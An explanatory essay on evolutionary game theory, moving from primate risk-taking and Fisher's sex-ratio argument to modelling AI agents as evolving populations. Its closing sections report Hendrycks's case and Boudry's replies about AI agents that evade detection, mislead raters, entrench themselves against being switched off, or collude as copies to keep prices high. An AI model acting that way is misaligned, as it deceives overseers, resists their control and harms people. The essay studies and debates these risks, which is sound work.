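The clearest attempt to trace a preference to a species' past concerns attitudes to risk, which can affect which equilibrium a population reaches in a coordination game. In the simplest tests, an animal chooses alone, so there is no equilibrium to predict. Its choices are compared with those of an animal that maximises its average amount of food, which would be indifferent between a certain reward and a gamble with the same average.

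Heilbronner, Rosati and colleagues (2008), in *A fruit in the hand or two in the bush?*, found that chimpanzees preferred the gamble and bonobos the fixed reward. They had predicted this from the animals' feeding ecology. Both species eat fruit and ground plants, but bonobos may rely more on the plants, which are abundant all year. Chimpanzees depend more on fruit, which is less reliably available (*A Bonobo in the Hand or Two Chimps in the Bush?*, Scientific American).

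A larger experiment, reported in *Chimpanzees and Bonobos Exhibit Emotional Responses to Decision Outcomes*, had a similar result. The 24 chimpanzees gambled on 65 per cent of trials and the 13 bonobos on 39 per cent. The species differed when the safe option was one or three pieces of food, but not when it was six. Both species therefore responded to the size of the safe reward, which makes it less likely that one of them misunderstood the task.

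How much risk a species will take is harder to establish. The title of *Reduced risk-seeking in chimpanzees in a zero-outcome game* indicates that chimpanzees took fewer risks when a gamble could leave them with nothing. *Sex and Age Differences in Decision-Making Under Risk* reviews evidence that primates with variable food supplies, such as chimpanzees, orangutans, capuchins and rhesus macaques, tended to gamble, while bonobos, gorillas and several lemurs avoided risk. But more recent studies have found that chimpanzees, capuchins and macaques range from risk-seeking to risk-averse, depending on the task. Researchers therefore need to show that a species has a consistent attitude to risk before they try to explain it.

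### Evidence for an evolutionary explanation

Chimpanzees and bonobos are a good pair to compare because they are closely related, which leaves fewer differences that could explain the result. But they differ in dominance, aggression and sexual behaviour as well as diet, and any of these might be connected with risk-taking. A single pair is also a weak test of the theory, because even if diet had nothing to do with risk-taking, the species with the less reliable food would still take more risks about half the time.

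Adding more species helps only if they provide independent evidence. Suppose ten related monkey species eat unpredictable fruit and gamble, while ten related lemur species eat leaves and choose the safe option. If each group inherited both its diet and its attitude to risk from a common ancestor, the 20 species amount to one comparison. Researchers can control for shared descent by using the family tree to count separate changes in diet. Suppose five pairs of sister species had diverged in diet independently. If the species with less reliable food gambled more in all five pairs, the probability of that result by chance would be 1 in 32.

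The animals would also need similar upbringings and experience of experiments, given how much the Texas and Georgia chimpanzees differed. To attribute the difference to genetic evolution, researchers would need evidence that the trait is inherited, for instance that relatives who grew up apart have similar attitudes to risk.

Even if chimpanzees and bonobos both accept nearly any offer in the ultimatum game, that would not settle when the human tendency to reject unfair offers evolved. Chimpanzees and bonobos share an ancestor that lived after their lineage split from ours. Human ancestors could have gained the tendency after that split, or the common ancestor of all three species could have had it and the later ancestor of chimpanzees and bonobos lost it. Each account requires one change. Comparable tests with gorillas and orangutans, which branched off earlier, could help. If these species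 also accepted unfair offers, a single gain in the human lineage would be the simpler explanation.

Humans may differ from other species in their capacity to learn from others which offers to refuse, rather than in an evolved tendency to reject unfair ones. Tsimane and Quichua responders accepted every offer, and Au responders refused some that gave them more than half.

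## Can an equilibrium explain behaviour without its history?

Researchers need evidence from several related species to find out when a trait evolved, and they often don't have it. For some traits they may not need it. If every plausible past would have led to the same behaviour, knowing which one happened seems to add nothing to the explanation. The philosopher Elliott Sober described explanations of this kind in *Equilibrium explanation* (1983), with the sex ratio as his main example.

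### Why males and females are about equally common

In many species most males never mate, yet there are about as many males as females. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of the northern elephant seal, whose unmated males seem useless. The biologist R. A. Fisher explained the pattern in 1930 by counting grandchildren. Carl Düsing had published the core of the argument in 1884, as Sober describes in *Sex Ratio Theory, Ancient and Modern*.

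Every child has one father and one mother, so the males of a generation have as many children in total as the females. If m males and f females have N children, males average N/m and females N/f. For example, if 100 males and 200 females have 600 children, males average 6 each and females 3. A parent with four sons in that generation can expect 24 grandchildren, a parent with four daughters 12, and a parent with two of each 18. If children inherit a tendency to have sons, the tendency spreads and males become more common. The advantage of having sons shrinks as the sex ratio evens out, and disappears when the numbers are equal. If males start out more common, the advantage is in having daughters instead.

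Sons average the same number of children however unequally the males share the matings. If 10 of the 100 males father 60 children each and the rest father none, a son has a one in ten chance of having 60, so the average is still 6. Charles Darwin proposed a similar argument in 1871, but Sober thinks it relied on monogamy, under which surplus members of one sex find no partner. Darwin withdrew the argument three years later without saying why.

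More generally, if males make up a share r of a generation, a parent whose offspring include a share s of sons can expect a number of grandchildren proportional to

s/r + (1 − s)/(1 − r).

When r is one third, this equals 1.5 + 1.5s, so more sons always means more grandchildren. When r is one half, it equals 2 whatever s is. As in the half-and-half mixture of Hawks and Doves, every strategy does equally well at the equilibrium, and any departure favours the strategies that restore the equilibrium.

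Suppose some parents have 75 per cent sons and the rest have 25 per cent, and each type's share grows in proportion to the grandchildren it leaves. One population starts out one third male and another two thirds male. After five rounds of selection they are 45 and 55 per cent male, and after ten rounds 49 and 51 per cent. A biologist who arrived much later would find the same ratio in both. Sober holds that a causal explanation describes an earlier state of the population and the forces that moved it to the present one. Fisher's argument does not identify the earlier state, because almost any starting point would have led to the same ratio.

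### What the argument assumes

The reasoning depends on four premises:

- The population has only one stable resting point.
- Every plausible starting point leads there.
- The population has had enough time to arrive.
- The variation that selection needed was available.

If all four hold, the population should now be at the equilibrium, and a record of its path would not change the prediction.

Fisher's model has a single equilibrium, but it isn't always at equal numbers of males and females. Parents have limited food and time, and in equilibrium they spend the same total amount on each sex. *Moving Beyond Causes* (Rice 2013) gives a formula from the biologist Eric Charnov. If a son takes C₁ resources to raise and a daughter takes C₂, the equilibrium share of males is C₂/(C₁ + C₂). If sons take twice the resources of daughters, the share is one third, and the population of 100 males and 200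 females is already at equilibrium. A son still has twice as many children as a daughter, but his parents could have raised two daughters with the same resources.

Other circumstances also change the equilibrium ratio. *Models of Sex Ratio Evolution* notes that biologists have extended Fisher's principle to many cases that his original account doesn't cover. In some parasitic wasps, for example, brothers compete mainly with each other for mates, so a mother does better with mostly daughters. Before using the argument, a biologist therefore has to know the costs and the mating system, and assume that both stayed much the same while the ratio evolved.

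Equilibria differ in how many of the plausible starting points lead to them. In Fisher's model, every population reaches the equilibrium unless it is entirely male or entirely female. Pendergraft's *In Defense of a Causal Requirement on Explanation* develops Sober's distinction between global equilibria like this one, which populations reach from almost any starting point, and local equilibria, which they reach only from a certain range. The smaller the range, the more an explanation must include about where the population started. To explain why a population hunts stag in the earlier Stag Hunt, an analyst has to add only that it started above the threshold. In the begging game, where honest signalling often had a small basin of attraction, the starting point would be a large part of the explanation.

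How long a population takes to reach equilibrium depends on how strong selection is, and selection on the sex ratio weakens near the equilibrium. With twice as many females as males, a son has twice as many children as a daughter. With 51 females to 49 males, he has only 4 per cent more, and in a small population chance could easily outweigh that. Rice points out that models of this kind usually assume an infinite population and constant selection pressures, although no real population has either. Even so, Orzack and Hardy (2021), in *Does the lack of heritability of human sex ratios require a rethink*, cite two experiments, including one with fish by David Conover and David Van Voorhees, that confirmed that selection can bring a population to the equilibrium.

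The variation requirement is harder to check. Parents must differ in their tendency to have sons, and their children must inherit some of the difference. Biologists have recently disagreed about whether humans meet this condition.

### The human sex ratio

In 2020, Brendan Zietsch and colleagues compared the children of more than 14 million pairs of Swedish siblings. If genes affected the tendency to have sons, people whose siblings had mostly sons should have had more sons themselves. The researchers estimated that genetic differences account for 0.06% of the variation in this tendency (a heritability of 0.0006), which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. They concluded that Fisher's principle was untenable as a framework for understanding human sex ratios.

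Orzack and Hardy reply that the principle requires inherited variation while the sex ratio is evolving, but not afterwards. At equilibrium, all parents might have the same genetic tendency to produce equal numbers of sons and daughters, in which case heritability is zero. Or there might be two equally common types of parent, one with only sons and the other with only daughters, in which case heritability is as high as it can be. They add that reaching an equilibrium generally erases evidence of the process that led to it.

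This protects Fisher's principle from the Swedish result. But if populations with different pasts become indistinguishable, finding one at the equilibrium doesn't by itself show that selection on the sex ratio brought it there.

An obvious alternative explanation for the human sex ratio is that men produce sperm with X and Y chromosomes in about equal numbers. Roughly half of all babies would therefore be boys even if selection had never acted on the sex ratio. Selection might have produced these equal numbers for another reason, by suppressing genes that get into more than half of a man's sperm. Orzack and Hardy also consider it possible that the chromosome system itself evolved because it produces equal numbers, or that both happened.

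These explanations predict the same ratio under normal conditions but different recoveries from a disturbance. Suppose a disaster killed half the men in a country. If sperm production is fixed at an even ratio, about half the babies born next would still be boys, whatever their parents' genes. If parents had inherited different tendencies to have sons or daughters, selection would favour those who had more sons, and more than half of births might be boys for some generations. To choose between the explanations, a biologist needs to know how inheritance works in the species and, ideally, how it came to work that way.

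Even if Fisher's principle is the right explanation, we can't tell from it when the selection happened. Many other primates have sex ratios at birth similar to ours. Orzack and Hardy suggest that the human ratio may date from the origin of apes, of primates or even of mammals, in which case humans largely inherited it.

It is also unclear which human ratio to compare with the prediction. Slightly more boys than girls are born in most populations, but males die at higher rates, so the numbers are equal for only a small part of a generation's lifetime. In 1710 the physician John Arbuthnot reported that London christening records showed more boys than girls in each of 82 consecutive years. He argued that Providence supplied the extra boys so that the numbers would be even at the age of marriage. Fisher's prediction applies to the age when parents stop investing in their children, and nobody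 knows exactly when that is for humans.

Fisher's argument is better at explaining why so many species have equal numbers of males and females. A chain of accidents might explain equality in one species, but it doesn't explain well why equality recurs in lineages with very different pasts. However, as in the comparisons of diet and risk-taking, species that inherited the same chromosome system from one ancestor don't count as separate cases.

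### Whether the explanation is causal

Many philosophers hold that explaining an event means saying something about its causes. Causes lie in the past, so on this view an explanation must include at least some history. Sober presented Fisher's argument as a counterexample to this view.

Rice goes further than Sober, arguing that such models can explain more by leaving causes out. A model that traced the ancestry of one species would apply only to that species. Fisher's model applies to species that determine sex in different ways, because it relies only on the trade-off between sons and daughters and on selection being able to reach the best available strategy. Rice does not think a trade-off is a cause, because it isn't an event or process that precedes the outcome.

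Skow (2017), in *Levels of Reasons and Causal Explanation*, defends the causal view by separating the reasons an event happened from the reasons those count as reasons. In his example, Jill throws a rock at a window and Joan catches it. The window is intact because Joan caught the rock. Jill's throw is not a reason the window is intact, but it is the reason Joan's catch made a difference. Skow thinks the cause of today's equal sex ratio is that the population was never entirely male or entirely female. Fisher's claims about what would have happened from each starting ratio explain why such a weak condition was enough.

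Skow's answer keeps only a little history in the explanation, and it seems incomplete. A population in which sons take twice as many resources to raise as daughters was also never entirely male or entirely female, yet it would end up one third male. To explain why a ratio is one half instead of one third, a biologist has to mention the resources each sex requires. Skow could treat these requirements as a reason why the cause explains the ratio, but they are the main difference between the two populations. *There May Yet Be Non-Causal Explanations (of Particular Events)* criticises an earlier argument of Skow's for relying on too permissive a theory of causal explanation.

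On the philosopher James Woodward's interventionist account, an explanation shows how the outcome would change if someone manipulated the factors behind it. Jansson (2014), in *Causal Theories of Explanation and the Challenge of Explanatory Disagreement*, notes that Woodward is willing to count even equilibrium explanations as causal. On this account, the final ratio in the sex-ratio model is explained by the resources needed to raise each sex, not by the starting ratio. Doubling the resources needed to raise a son lowers the final share of males from one half to one third, while moving the starting share from one third to two thirds leaves the final share at one half.

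Rice objects that nobody could change a trade-off in a living population without changing much else. To remove the trade-off between mating and searching for mates, for instance, an experimenter would have to let animals spend the same minute on both. The objection is good for time but weaker for the cost of sons, since we can easily imagine a change that made sons need more food.

Pendergraft accepts that explanations must provide causal information, suitably defined, but denies that more of it always makes an explanation better. The denial matters more for the role of history. A list of the sex ratio in every century since the Stone Age would contain many more causes than Fisher's argument does, but it wouldn't make it clearer why the ratio is equal. Sober and Rice could agree. Still, none of these positions makes the past entirely irrelevant. Skow's cause is a fact about the past, and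 the costs in Woodward's account must have applied while the population was evolving. Rice requires a model's assumptions about selection to be accurate enough for the question, and the Swedish data don't settle whether they are for humans.

### Origin and persistence

Another criticism, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, is that evolutionary models of social practices explain neither how a practice began nor why it persists. The origin of a practice is a unique historical event, which historians and archaeologists have to discover. A model may rule out some possible histories but will rarely leave only one, and a modeller can produce nearly any result by adjusting the starting point and the rule of change. Researchers can also observe that a practice persists without using a model.

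Much of this debate concerns Skyrms's work on dividing a cake. He concluded that roughly equal shares are likely to evolve, given some assortment and randomness, and called this "a beginning of an explanation of the origin of our concept of justice". Philosophers including Justin D'Arms and Philip Kitcher responded. In the title of one reply, D'Arms asked what evolutionary game theory explains when it explains morality.

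The complaint about persistence is the easier one to answer. Observing that a custom has lasted doesn't show what would end it. Suppose players in the cake game can demand a third, half or two thirds of the cake. A population of fair players, who demand half, resists greedy newcomers, who demand two thirds. If some fair players start demanding only a third, greedy newcomers can profit from these modest players, but greed does better than fairness only once the modest players make up more than three quarters of the population. The records of a society that had always divided equally would not show that threshold.

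Defenders of evolutionary models usually reply that a model shows how a practice could have arisen. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that everyone already knew fair division was possible, since it exists. But its existence doesn't show that people could arrive at it merely by copying successful behaviour, without any prior idea of fairness. The model shows that this is possible, though not that it happened.

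A model can also show how robust an outcome is, and so how much a historian would need to find out. With an assortment of one fifth, nearly all of Skyrms's starting points led to fair division. If that result held for every kind of assortment, a historian who had established that people tended to meet their own type could ignore the starting point.

However, the result depends on which players tend to meet their own kind. In Skyrms's model every type does, so greedy players also meet one another more often and get nothing. Suppose instead that only fair players seek each other out, again in a fifth of their encounters, and everyone else meets at random. In a population that is half modest and half greedy, a rare fair player then averages ½(0.2 + 0.8 × ½) = 0.30. The others average about 0.33, so fair players die out. To spread, they would have to seek each other out in more than a third of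 their encounters. A historian would therefore still have to find out who met whom, though this is a much smaller task than reconstructing every step by which a custom arose.

### Leaving out inheritance

Most of the biological models described so far assume that offspring copy a parent's strategy. In 1984 the biologist Alan Grafen named this assumption the phenotypic gambit, after the phenotype, an organism's observable traits. Researchers who use it study a behaviour as if each strategy had its own gene variant and mutation had given every strategy a chance to spread. They are betting that the real genetics, which they usually don't know, would lead to the same result.

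Sexual reproduction can prevent the most successful strategy from becoming universal. Suppose the strategy appears only in animals that carry two different versions of a gene, A and a. When two of these animals mate, on average only half their offspring also carry one of each, while a quarter carry two copies of A and a quarter carry two copies of a. An ESS test would miss this because it assumes that offspring use the same strategy as their parents. Sickle-cell disease is the standard medical example. People with one copy of the gene variant have some protection against malaria, but those with two copies have the disease.

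In other cases the variation may be missing. Orzack and Hardy note that sex chromosomes may greatly limit how far selection can now change the sex ratio. An animal that would benefit from having only daughters may have no way to do so. A species can also keep a trait mainly because its ancestors had it, which biologists call phylogenetic inertia. Orzack and Hardy say that researchers who compare human sex ratios with theory rarely consider this possibility, which can make their conclusions ambiguous.

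Biologists who rely on the gambit can reply that these problems are usually minor. Animal breeders have changed many traits by selection, which suggests that useful variation is seldom absent for long. New mutations may also eventually overcome a constraint, as when a second gene makes a successful strategy breed true. Fisher had no evidence of genes for the sex ratio when he wrote, and requiring biologists to find the genes first would have prevented much successful work. Rice adds that modellers simplify inheritance because they expect the same strategy to evolve under many genetic systems.

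He describes a successful example, Geoffrey Parker's 1978 study of dung flies. A female mates with several males, and the second of two males fertilises about 80 per cent of her eggs. A male fertilises more eggs by copulating for longer, but each extra minute adds less than the one before and delays his search for another female. Searching and guarding the female took 156 minutes per mating on average. From these measurements Parker calculated that a male would fertilise eggs fastest by copulating for 41 minutes, which is close to the observed average of 36. His calculation used no information about the flies' genes or ancestors.

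The five-minute gap between the predicted 41 minutes and the observed average of 36 may show where the gambit is less reliable. If fertilisation follows a simple exponential curve and the best stopping point is 41 minutes, a male who stops at 36 fertilises eggs only about half a per cent more slowly. Selection against stopping early would then be weak, so a modest genetic constraint or a habit inherited from an ancestral species could keep the average at 36. The gap could also come from a disadvantage of longer mating that Parker didn't measure. Comparing related species of fly might help to separate these possibilities, but calculating the optimum more exactly would not.

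## Treating AI agents as an evolving population

In Parker's model of dung flies, a strategy was a number of minutes and fitness was the rate at which a male fertilised eggs. AI agents have no obvious equivalents, because an agent's behaviour depends on its model, its instructions and the code around it, and people decide how many copies to run. A modeller therefore has to choose what counts as strategy, fitness and inheritance.

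### What evolves

The theory could apply at several levels, each with its own time scale:

| Strategy | Fitness | Inheritance | One generation |
|---|---|---|---|
| An action open to a learning agent | Reward | The agent repeats actions that paid | One round of play |
| A program that a language model writes | Score in the game | The model revises its last program | One match |
| A model plus a user's instructions | Payoff to the user | Users copy successful peers | However long users wait before reconsidering |
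| A version of a model | Copies that customers run | Developers fine-tune or imitate it | Often months |
| An agent that copies itself | Copies that keep running | Copied files and instructions | The time copying takes |

In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025), language models wrote programs that played ten rounds of a game for them. The models then read their opponent's code and rewrote their own. The prompt set each model's goal, which was either to maximise its payoff, to maximise it without deception, or to deceive where that helped.

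Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, modelled 512 users. Each user's strategy consists of a language model and an attitude, Collective or Selfish, which the language model turns into a program. Users compare payoffs with a random peer and sometimes copy the peer's language model and attitude. They can't see the peer's program, so a user who copies a successful peer may get a program that plays differently.

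A user copies a peer with probability 1/(1 + e^(−βd)), where d is the peer's payoff minus the user's own and β is the strength of selection. With β = 1 and payoffs scaled from 0 to 1, a user with the worst possible payoff copies a peer with the best 73 per cent of the time, and a user with the best copies a peer with the worst 27 per cent of the time. For small differences in payoff, the net effect is close to Schlag's imitation rule, and so to the replicator equation. Users might reconsider every day or once a year, so Willis and colleagues claim to show where such a population is heading, but not how soon it would get there.

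The choice of fitness measure can reverse a prediction. Suppose model A scores higher in tests than model B. A earns its user 4 per task and costs 2 to run, while B earns 3 and costs 0.5. A survives if a developer keeps the model with the higher test score, but B spreads if users copy whoever makes the most profit per task, because B's profit is 2.5 and A's is 2.

The number of copies can also be a misleading measure of population size. If each model's developer decides when to replace it, a single decision can remove millions of copies at once, so accidents may not average out across ten million copies of five models as they would in a large population. The replicator equation suits a market where many users choose independently better than one where five companies choose for everybody. It also implies that a lost strategy never returns, but a developer who has kept the files can bring back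 a withdrawn model years later.

### Learning that follows the replicator equation

An agent that learns by trial and error can behave like an evolving population. Its possible actions are the strategies, and the probability of each action is that strategy's share of the population. Tilman Börgers and Rajiv Sarin (1997), in *Learning Through Reinforcement and Replicator Dynamics*, proved this for a simple learning rule from mathematical psychology.

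The rule requires payoffs between 0 and 1. When the agent chooses action i and receives a payoff u, it moves the probability pᵢ a fraction θu of the way towards 1 and shrinks the other probabilities in proportion. The step size θ determines how strongly one experience affects behaviour.

Write fᵢ for the average payoff from action i. With probability pᵢ, the agent chooses i, and pᵢ rises by θfᵢ(1 − pᵢ) on average. With probability pⱼ, it chooses another action j, and pᵢ falls by θfⱼpᵢ. Adding these up gives an average change of

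θpᵢ(fᵢ − f̄),

which is the replicator equation multiplied by θ. For example, suppose action A always pays 0.8 and action B 0.4, the agent chooses each half the time, and θ is 0.1. Choosing A raises the probability of A from 50 to 54 per cent, and choosing B lowers it to 48. The average change is a rise of one percentage point, exactly as the equation predicts.

Each change in the agent's behaviour depends on which action it happened to choose. As θ shrinks, the agent needs more rounds to change its behaviour by a given amount, so the randomness averages out. Its path then approaches the replicator equation's path over any fixed interval of that equation's time. If two agents learn by playing each other, their paths approach those of two populations that evolve together.

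Karl Tuyls, Katja Verbeeck and Tom Lenaerts (2003) derived a similar result in *A Selection-Mutation Model for Q-learning in Multi-Agent Systems*. In Q-learning, an agent keeps a running estimate of what each action is worth. In the version they studied, it usually chooses actions with high estimates but sometimes tries others, more often when a setting called the temperature, T, is high. If α is the learning rate, the probabilities approximately follow

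dxᵢ/dt = (α/T)xᵢ(fᵢ − f̄) + αxᵢ Σⱼ xⱼ ln(xⱼ/xᵢ).

The first term is the replicator equation again. The second works like mutation, because it raises the probability of rare actions and lowers that of common ones. An action that has nearly disappeared can therefore recover if it starts to do well, whereas Scissors could not recover in the imitating population once it had been lost.

This exploration also keeps the agents away from Nash equilibrium. In the Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0, two such learners with T = 1 end up cooperating about 23 per cent of the time, although defection always gives a higher payoff. With T = 0.2, they cooperate less than 1 per cent of the time.

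### Where the link breaks

These results hold only when the step size θ is small. If the same agent, with payoffs of 0.8 and 0.4, has θ = 1 and happens to choose B first, the probability of A drops from 50 to 30 per cent, and each further choice of B lowers it again. Overall, the agent has a 22 per cent chance of never trying A. With θ = 0.1, that chance is less than one in a million. Two agents with large steps can also both end up playing only Rock in Rock-Paper-Scissors, although the equation predicts endless cycles.

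The Q-learning equation also treats the agent as if it updated all its estimates equally often, but an ordinary Q-learner updates only the estimate for the action it has just chosen. In 2010, Michael Kaisers and Tuyls therefore proposed a modified algorithm that follows the equation more closely by making larger updates to the estimates for rarely chosen actions.

Neural networks depart further from the theory because the same parameters produce behaviour in many situations. The replicator equation assumes that the probability of one action in one situation can change without affecting behaviour elsewhere, but training a neural network agent to bargain harder may also change how it answers a request for help.

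Softmax policy gradient, a standard method for training networks, differs from the replicator equation even with just two actions. If x is the probability of the better action and D is its advantage in payoff, x grows at a rate of x(1 − x)D under the replicator equation and 2x²(1 − x)²D under the basic form of softmax policy gradient. The method is half as fast when x is 50 per cent and about 50 times slower when x is 1 per cent, so an agent can take far longer to return to an action it had nearly abandoned. *Neural Replicator Dynamics* (Daniel Hennes and colleagues, 2020) introduces a variant that removes this delay.

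The small-step results cover opponents that learn slowly alongside the agent, since the equations allow payoffs to change as both sides adapt, but not an opponent that is suddenly replaced. An agent trained for months against one bidding program may meet a different one on its first day of use, and its learned probabilities will then reflect payoffs that no longer apply.

### Ranking agents with evolution

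Developers who have built several game-playing agents want to know which is best. Nash equilibria can be hard to compute and to choose between, so Shayegan Omidshafiei, Christos Papadimitriou and colleagues (2019) proposed an evolutionary ranking in *α-Rank*.

They imagine a population of m copies for each role in the game, all using the same agent. One copy then switches to a different agent, which either takes over its population or dies out before the next switch. If its payoff exceeds the resident's by Δ, it takes over with probability

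(1 − e^(−αΔ))/(1 − e^(−mαΔ)),

where α is now the strength of selection. If the payoffs are equal, the probability is 1/m. With m = 50 and α = 1, an agent with an advantage of 1 takes over 63 per cent of the time, and one with a disadvantage of 1 almost never does. Repeated takeovers produce a random walk among all combinations of agents. The ranking is the share of time the walk spends at each combination in the long run.

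This share exists and is unique for any finite α, so the analyst never has to choose between equilibria. In the effort game, low effort is the risk-dominant equilibrium and gets almost all of the share under strong selection. If agent A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, the walk keeps cycling through all three, and each agent's share is one third.

The ranking still depends on which agents the developers entered. If they add a second agent that plays exactly like B, two of the three possible newcomers can beat C when it is the resident, so the walk leaves C sooner. With strong selection, A's share rises to 40 per cent and C's falls to 20, though neither has changed how it plays. The number of combinations also grows quickly, reaching 10,000 with ten candidates for each of four roles.

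α-Rank also ignores the starting point. Like stochastic stability, it describes a long run that might take far longer than any of the agents stay in use. A developer can use it to compare agents but not to forecast which one customers will be running next year.

### Training as formative history

Before a language-model agent plays its first game, training has shaped how it will respond to an opponent, a rule or an offer. Developers first train the model to predict text, most of it written by people. They then tune it, for instance by rewarding answers that human raters prefer.

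The indirect evolutionary approach describes this arrangement well, with the training reward as fitness and the resulting disposition as a preference. After release, the model's parameters usually stay fixed, so if defection becomes more profitable in the market, the model doesn't become less cooperative by itself. Someone has to retrain it, change its instructions or replace it.

An analyst who knows only the payoff table may therefore predict the wrong behaviour. Suppose a company enters a model in a Prisoner's Dilemma of exactly ten rounds, and the model plays tit-for-tat because it learned that strategy from its training data. Against a cooperative partner, it will cooperate even in the last round, when defecting would score 5 instead of 3. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner note that well-known strategies for this game appear heavily in training data. They also used a game of collecting coins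 on a grid, in which a model has to devise a strategy rather than recall one.

Preferences inferred from an agent's choices help only if they carry over to new situations. The philosopher Maarten Boudry argues in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* that much apparently malicious behaviour comes from models continuing a story. A model in a scenario about a rogue AI writes what a rogue AI would say, and in a romance it declares its love. If he is right, payoffs inferred from a model's choices in one scenario may not predict its choices in another with the same numbers, much as the Orma gave differently in a game they recognised as a *harambee*. Willis and colleagues guarded against a smaller version of this problem by describing each attitude with four different words, such as "altruistic" and "prosocial", so that no single word would determine the result.

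*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond et al., 2025) treats selection pressures as one of seven risk factors for groups of AI agents. These pressures come from training and from the later choices of people who deploy and use the agents. Training against competitors can favour aggressive dispositions, which an evolutionary model of the training games might predict. Training on human text can also pass on undesirable human dispositions, but these come from outside the training games, so the modeller has to measure them.

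### Copies that meet each other

Developers can also produce assortment by running many copies of one model, but only if the copies meet each other more often than they would by chance. If a model accounts for 1 per cent of all agents and partners meet at random, its copies meet each other in 1 per cent of their encounters. That share rises to at least 50 per cent if one firm runs all the copies and half of their encounters are with copies in other departments of the firm.

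In the Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0, a cooperative model with that degree of assortment earns about 1.5 among defectors, who earn 1, so a firm that judged models by payoff would keep the cooperative one. This cooperation isn't always good for people, since copies of a model that bid for rival suppliers might cooperate by keeping prices high.

Copies may also be able to recognise each other. In the open-source games that Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner studied, each program can read the other's code before acting. A program could therefore cooperate if the opponent's code is identical to its own and defect otherwise. Two copies of this program earn 3 each, and a player who switches to any other program earns at most 1, so mutual cooperation is an equilibrium even in a single round. A selfish program can't pose as a copy, because the code that the opponent reads is the code that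 runs. However, the arrangement is fragile, because changing a variable's name in one of two identical programs would make them defect against each other.

### The case that competition selects for selfish AI

The largest dispute in this area concerns the long-run effect of selection on AI agents. Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, predicts that the most influential ones will be selfish. His argument has four premises:

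1. AI agents vary, later versions resemble earlier ones, and some versions spread more than others. These are the biologist Richard Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection.
2. Competition between companies and between countries will make this selection stronger than developers' efforts to keep AI safe.
3. Natural selection usually favours selfish behaviour, meaning behaviour that spreads an agent's own information at others' expense, whether or not the agent intends it.
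4. The mechanisms that make some animals altruistic won't make AI agents altruistic towards people.

The first premise is easy to accept. Developers reuse designs and data, so even a model trained from scratch resembles earlier ones. To support the second, Hendrycks cites the shift in chess programs from rules that engineers could inspect to neural networks that they understand much less well. Developers accepted the loss of transparency because the networks performed better.

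He illustrates the third premise with two companies' agents, one instructed never to break the law and the other never to get caught breaking it. The second has more options, so it will generally do better. Likewise, an agent that has become part of daily operations is more likely to survive than one that is easy to switch off.

For the fourth premise, Hendrycks considers the biological explanations of altruism. Reciprocity requires people to have something to offer in return, which they may not have once AI agents are much more capable. Kin selection favours helping a relative when the benefit multiplied by the degree of relatedness exceeds the cost. (Hendrycks states this inequality backwards, but his conclusion doesn't depend on it.) AI agents would be more closely related to one another than to humans. Selection between groups would favour groups that include people only if people made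 those groups more successful.

### Domestication

In *The Selfish Machine?*, Boudry and Friederich accept that AI development meets Lewontin's conditions but deny that selfishness follows. Dog breeding meets them too, and it has produced many obedient and gentle animals. Breeders kill aggressive dogs or prevent them from reproducing, so aggression lowers fitness. Boudry and Friederich think Hendrycks shows that AIs undergo selection in this broad sense, but then draws conclusions that hold only for blind selection, in which nobody chooses who reproduces.

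Biologists usually call a population domesticated if humans control its reproduction. AI models meet that definition, since developers decide which to build, release and withdraw. A domesticated population can still be dangerous. People have bred some dogs to fight, and an army could select AI systems for their ability to kill. Boudry and Friederich claim only that the outcome depends on what the people doing the selecting want.

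They also describe how AI development differs from typical biological evolution. Companies borrow ideas from rivals, so a model can inherit features from many lineages at once. Engineers can redesign a system completely instead of waiting for small mutations, and they have some idea of what a change will do. These differences make it harder to predict AI traits by analogy with wild animals.

Competition need not erode safety either. Airlines compete for passengers who want safe flights, and flying has become much safer. Boudry and Friederich attribute this kind of progress to consumer preferences, regulation and liability. They concede that AI will be harder to regulate, because it has so many uses and engineers understand it less well than they understand aircraft.

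The domestication argument is strong for traits that harm the person doing the selecting, but weaker for traits that harm someone else. An owner gets rid of a dog that bites the family but may keep one that bites strangers. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, users who each choose the agent that earns them the highest payoff will all choose defectors, even though each user chooses deliberately. The replicator equation has no term for whether selection is blind or deliberate, so foresight changes the result only if it changes which agents people choose.

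### What breeders can't see

Deliberate selection also depends on what the selectors can observe. Hendrycks notes that raters reward answers they believe to be true, so an agent can gain by telling them what they expect to hear. Suppose an agent that cuts corners attracts 10 per cent more use per generation than an honest one, and developers detect and withdraw a share q of its copies each generation. The corner-cutting agent spreads if 1.1(1 − q) exceeds 1, so developers have to catch at least about 9 per cent of its copies every generation to stop it.

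Boudry and Friederich reply that an agent which deliberately hides selfish aims must already be selfish, so deception can't explain where selfishness came from. This is a fair answer to the argument about deliberate deception, but it doesn't cover an agent that has no aims of its own and misleads raters because training happened to reward misleading answers.

Three researchers in biology and AI reopened the dispute in 2026 with *Evolvable AI*, which distinguishes "breeder" scenarios, where humans control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, where selection arises without them. Tierra is an example of an ecosystem, a digital world in which programs copy themselves and compete for memory and processing time. Parasites evolved there without anyone designing them. The Darwin Gödel Machine, in which coding agents modify themselves to produce new versions, is harder to classify. *Evolvable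 AI* describes such techniques as moving closer to an ecosystem, but Boudry points out that humans chose the coding tests that largely determine which agents reproduce.

The paper's main objection to the domestication analogy is that farmers select for traits such as milk and fur, which don't affect their control over the animal. AI developers select for cognitive ability, which might affect their control over the AI. Boudry answers that chess programs have become far stronger than any human without becoming harder to control. That example shows that selecting for ability in one narrow task is safe, but it is weak evidence about agents that can write code, use the internet and learn how developers test them.

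In the paper, Boudry also argues that selection continues after agents are released. A developer may select for obedience, but platforms can then favour agents that hold people's attention, and criminals can favour those that evade filters. Boudry compares this to the breeding of medieval crops by many breeders, and thinks the breeders' varied preferences make it less likely that all agents will become selfish in the same way. He attributes any harm to human intentions rather than blind evolution, which may settle who is to blame but would not stop harmful agents from spreading.

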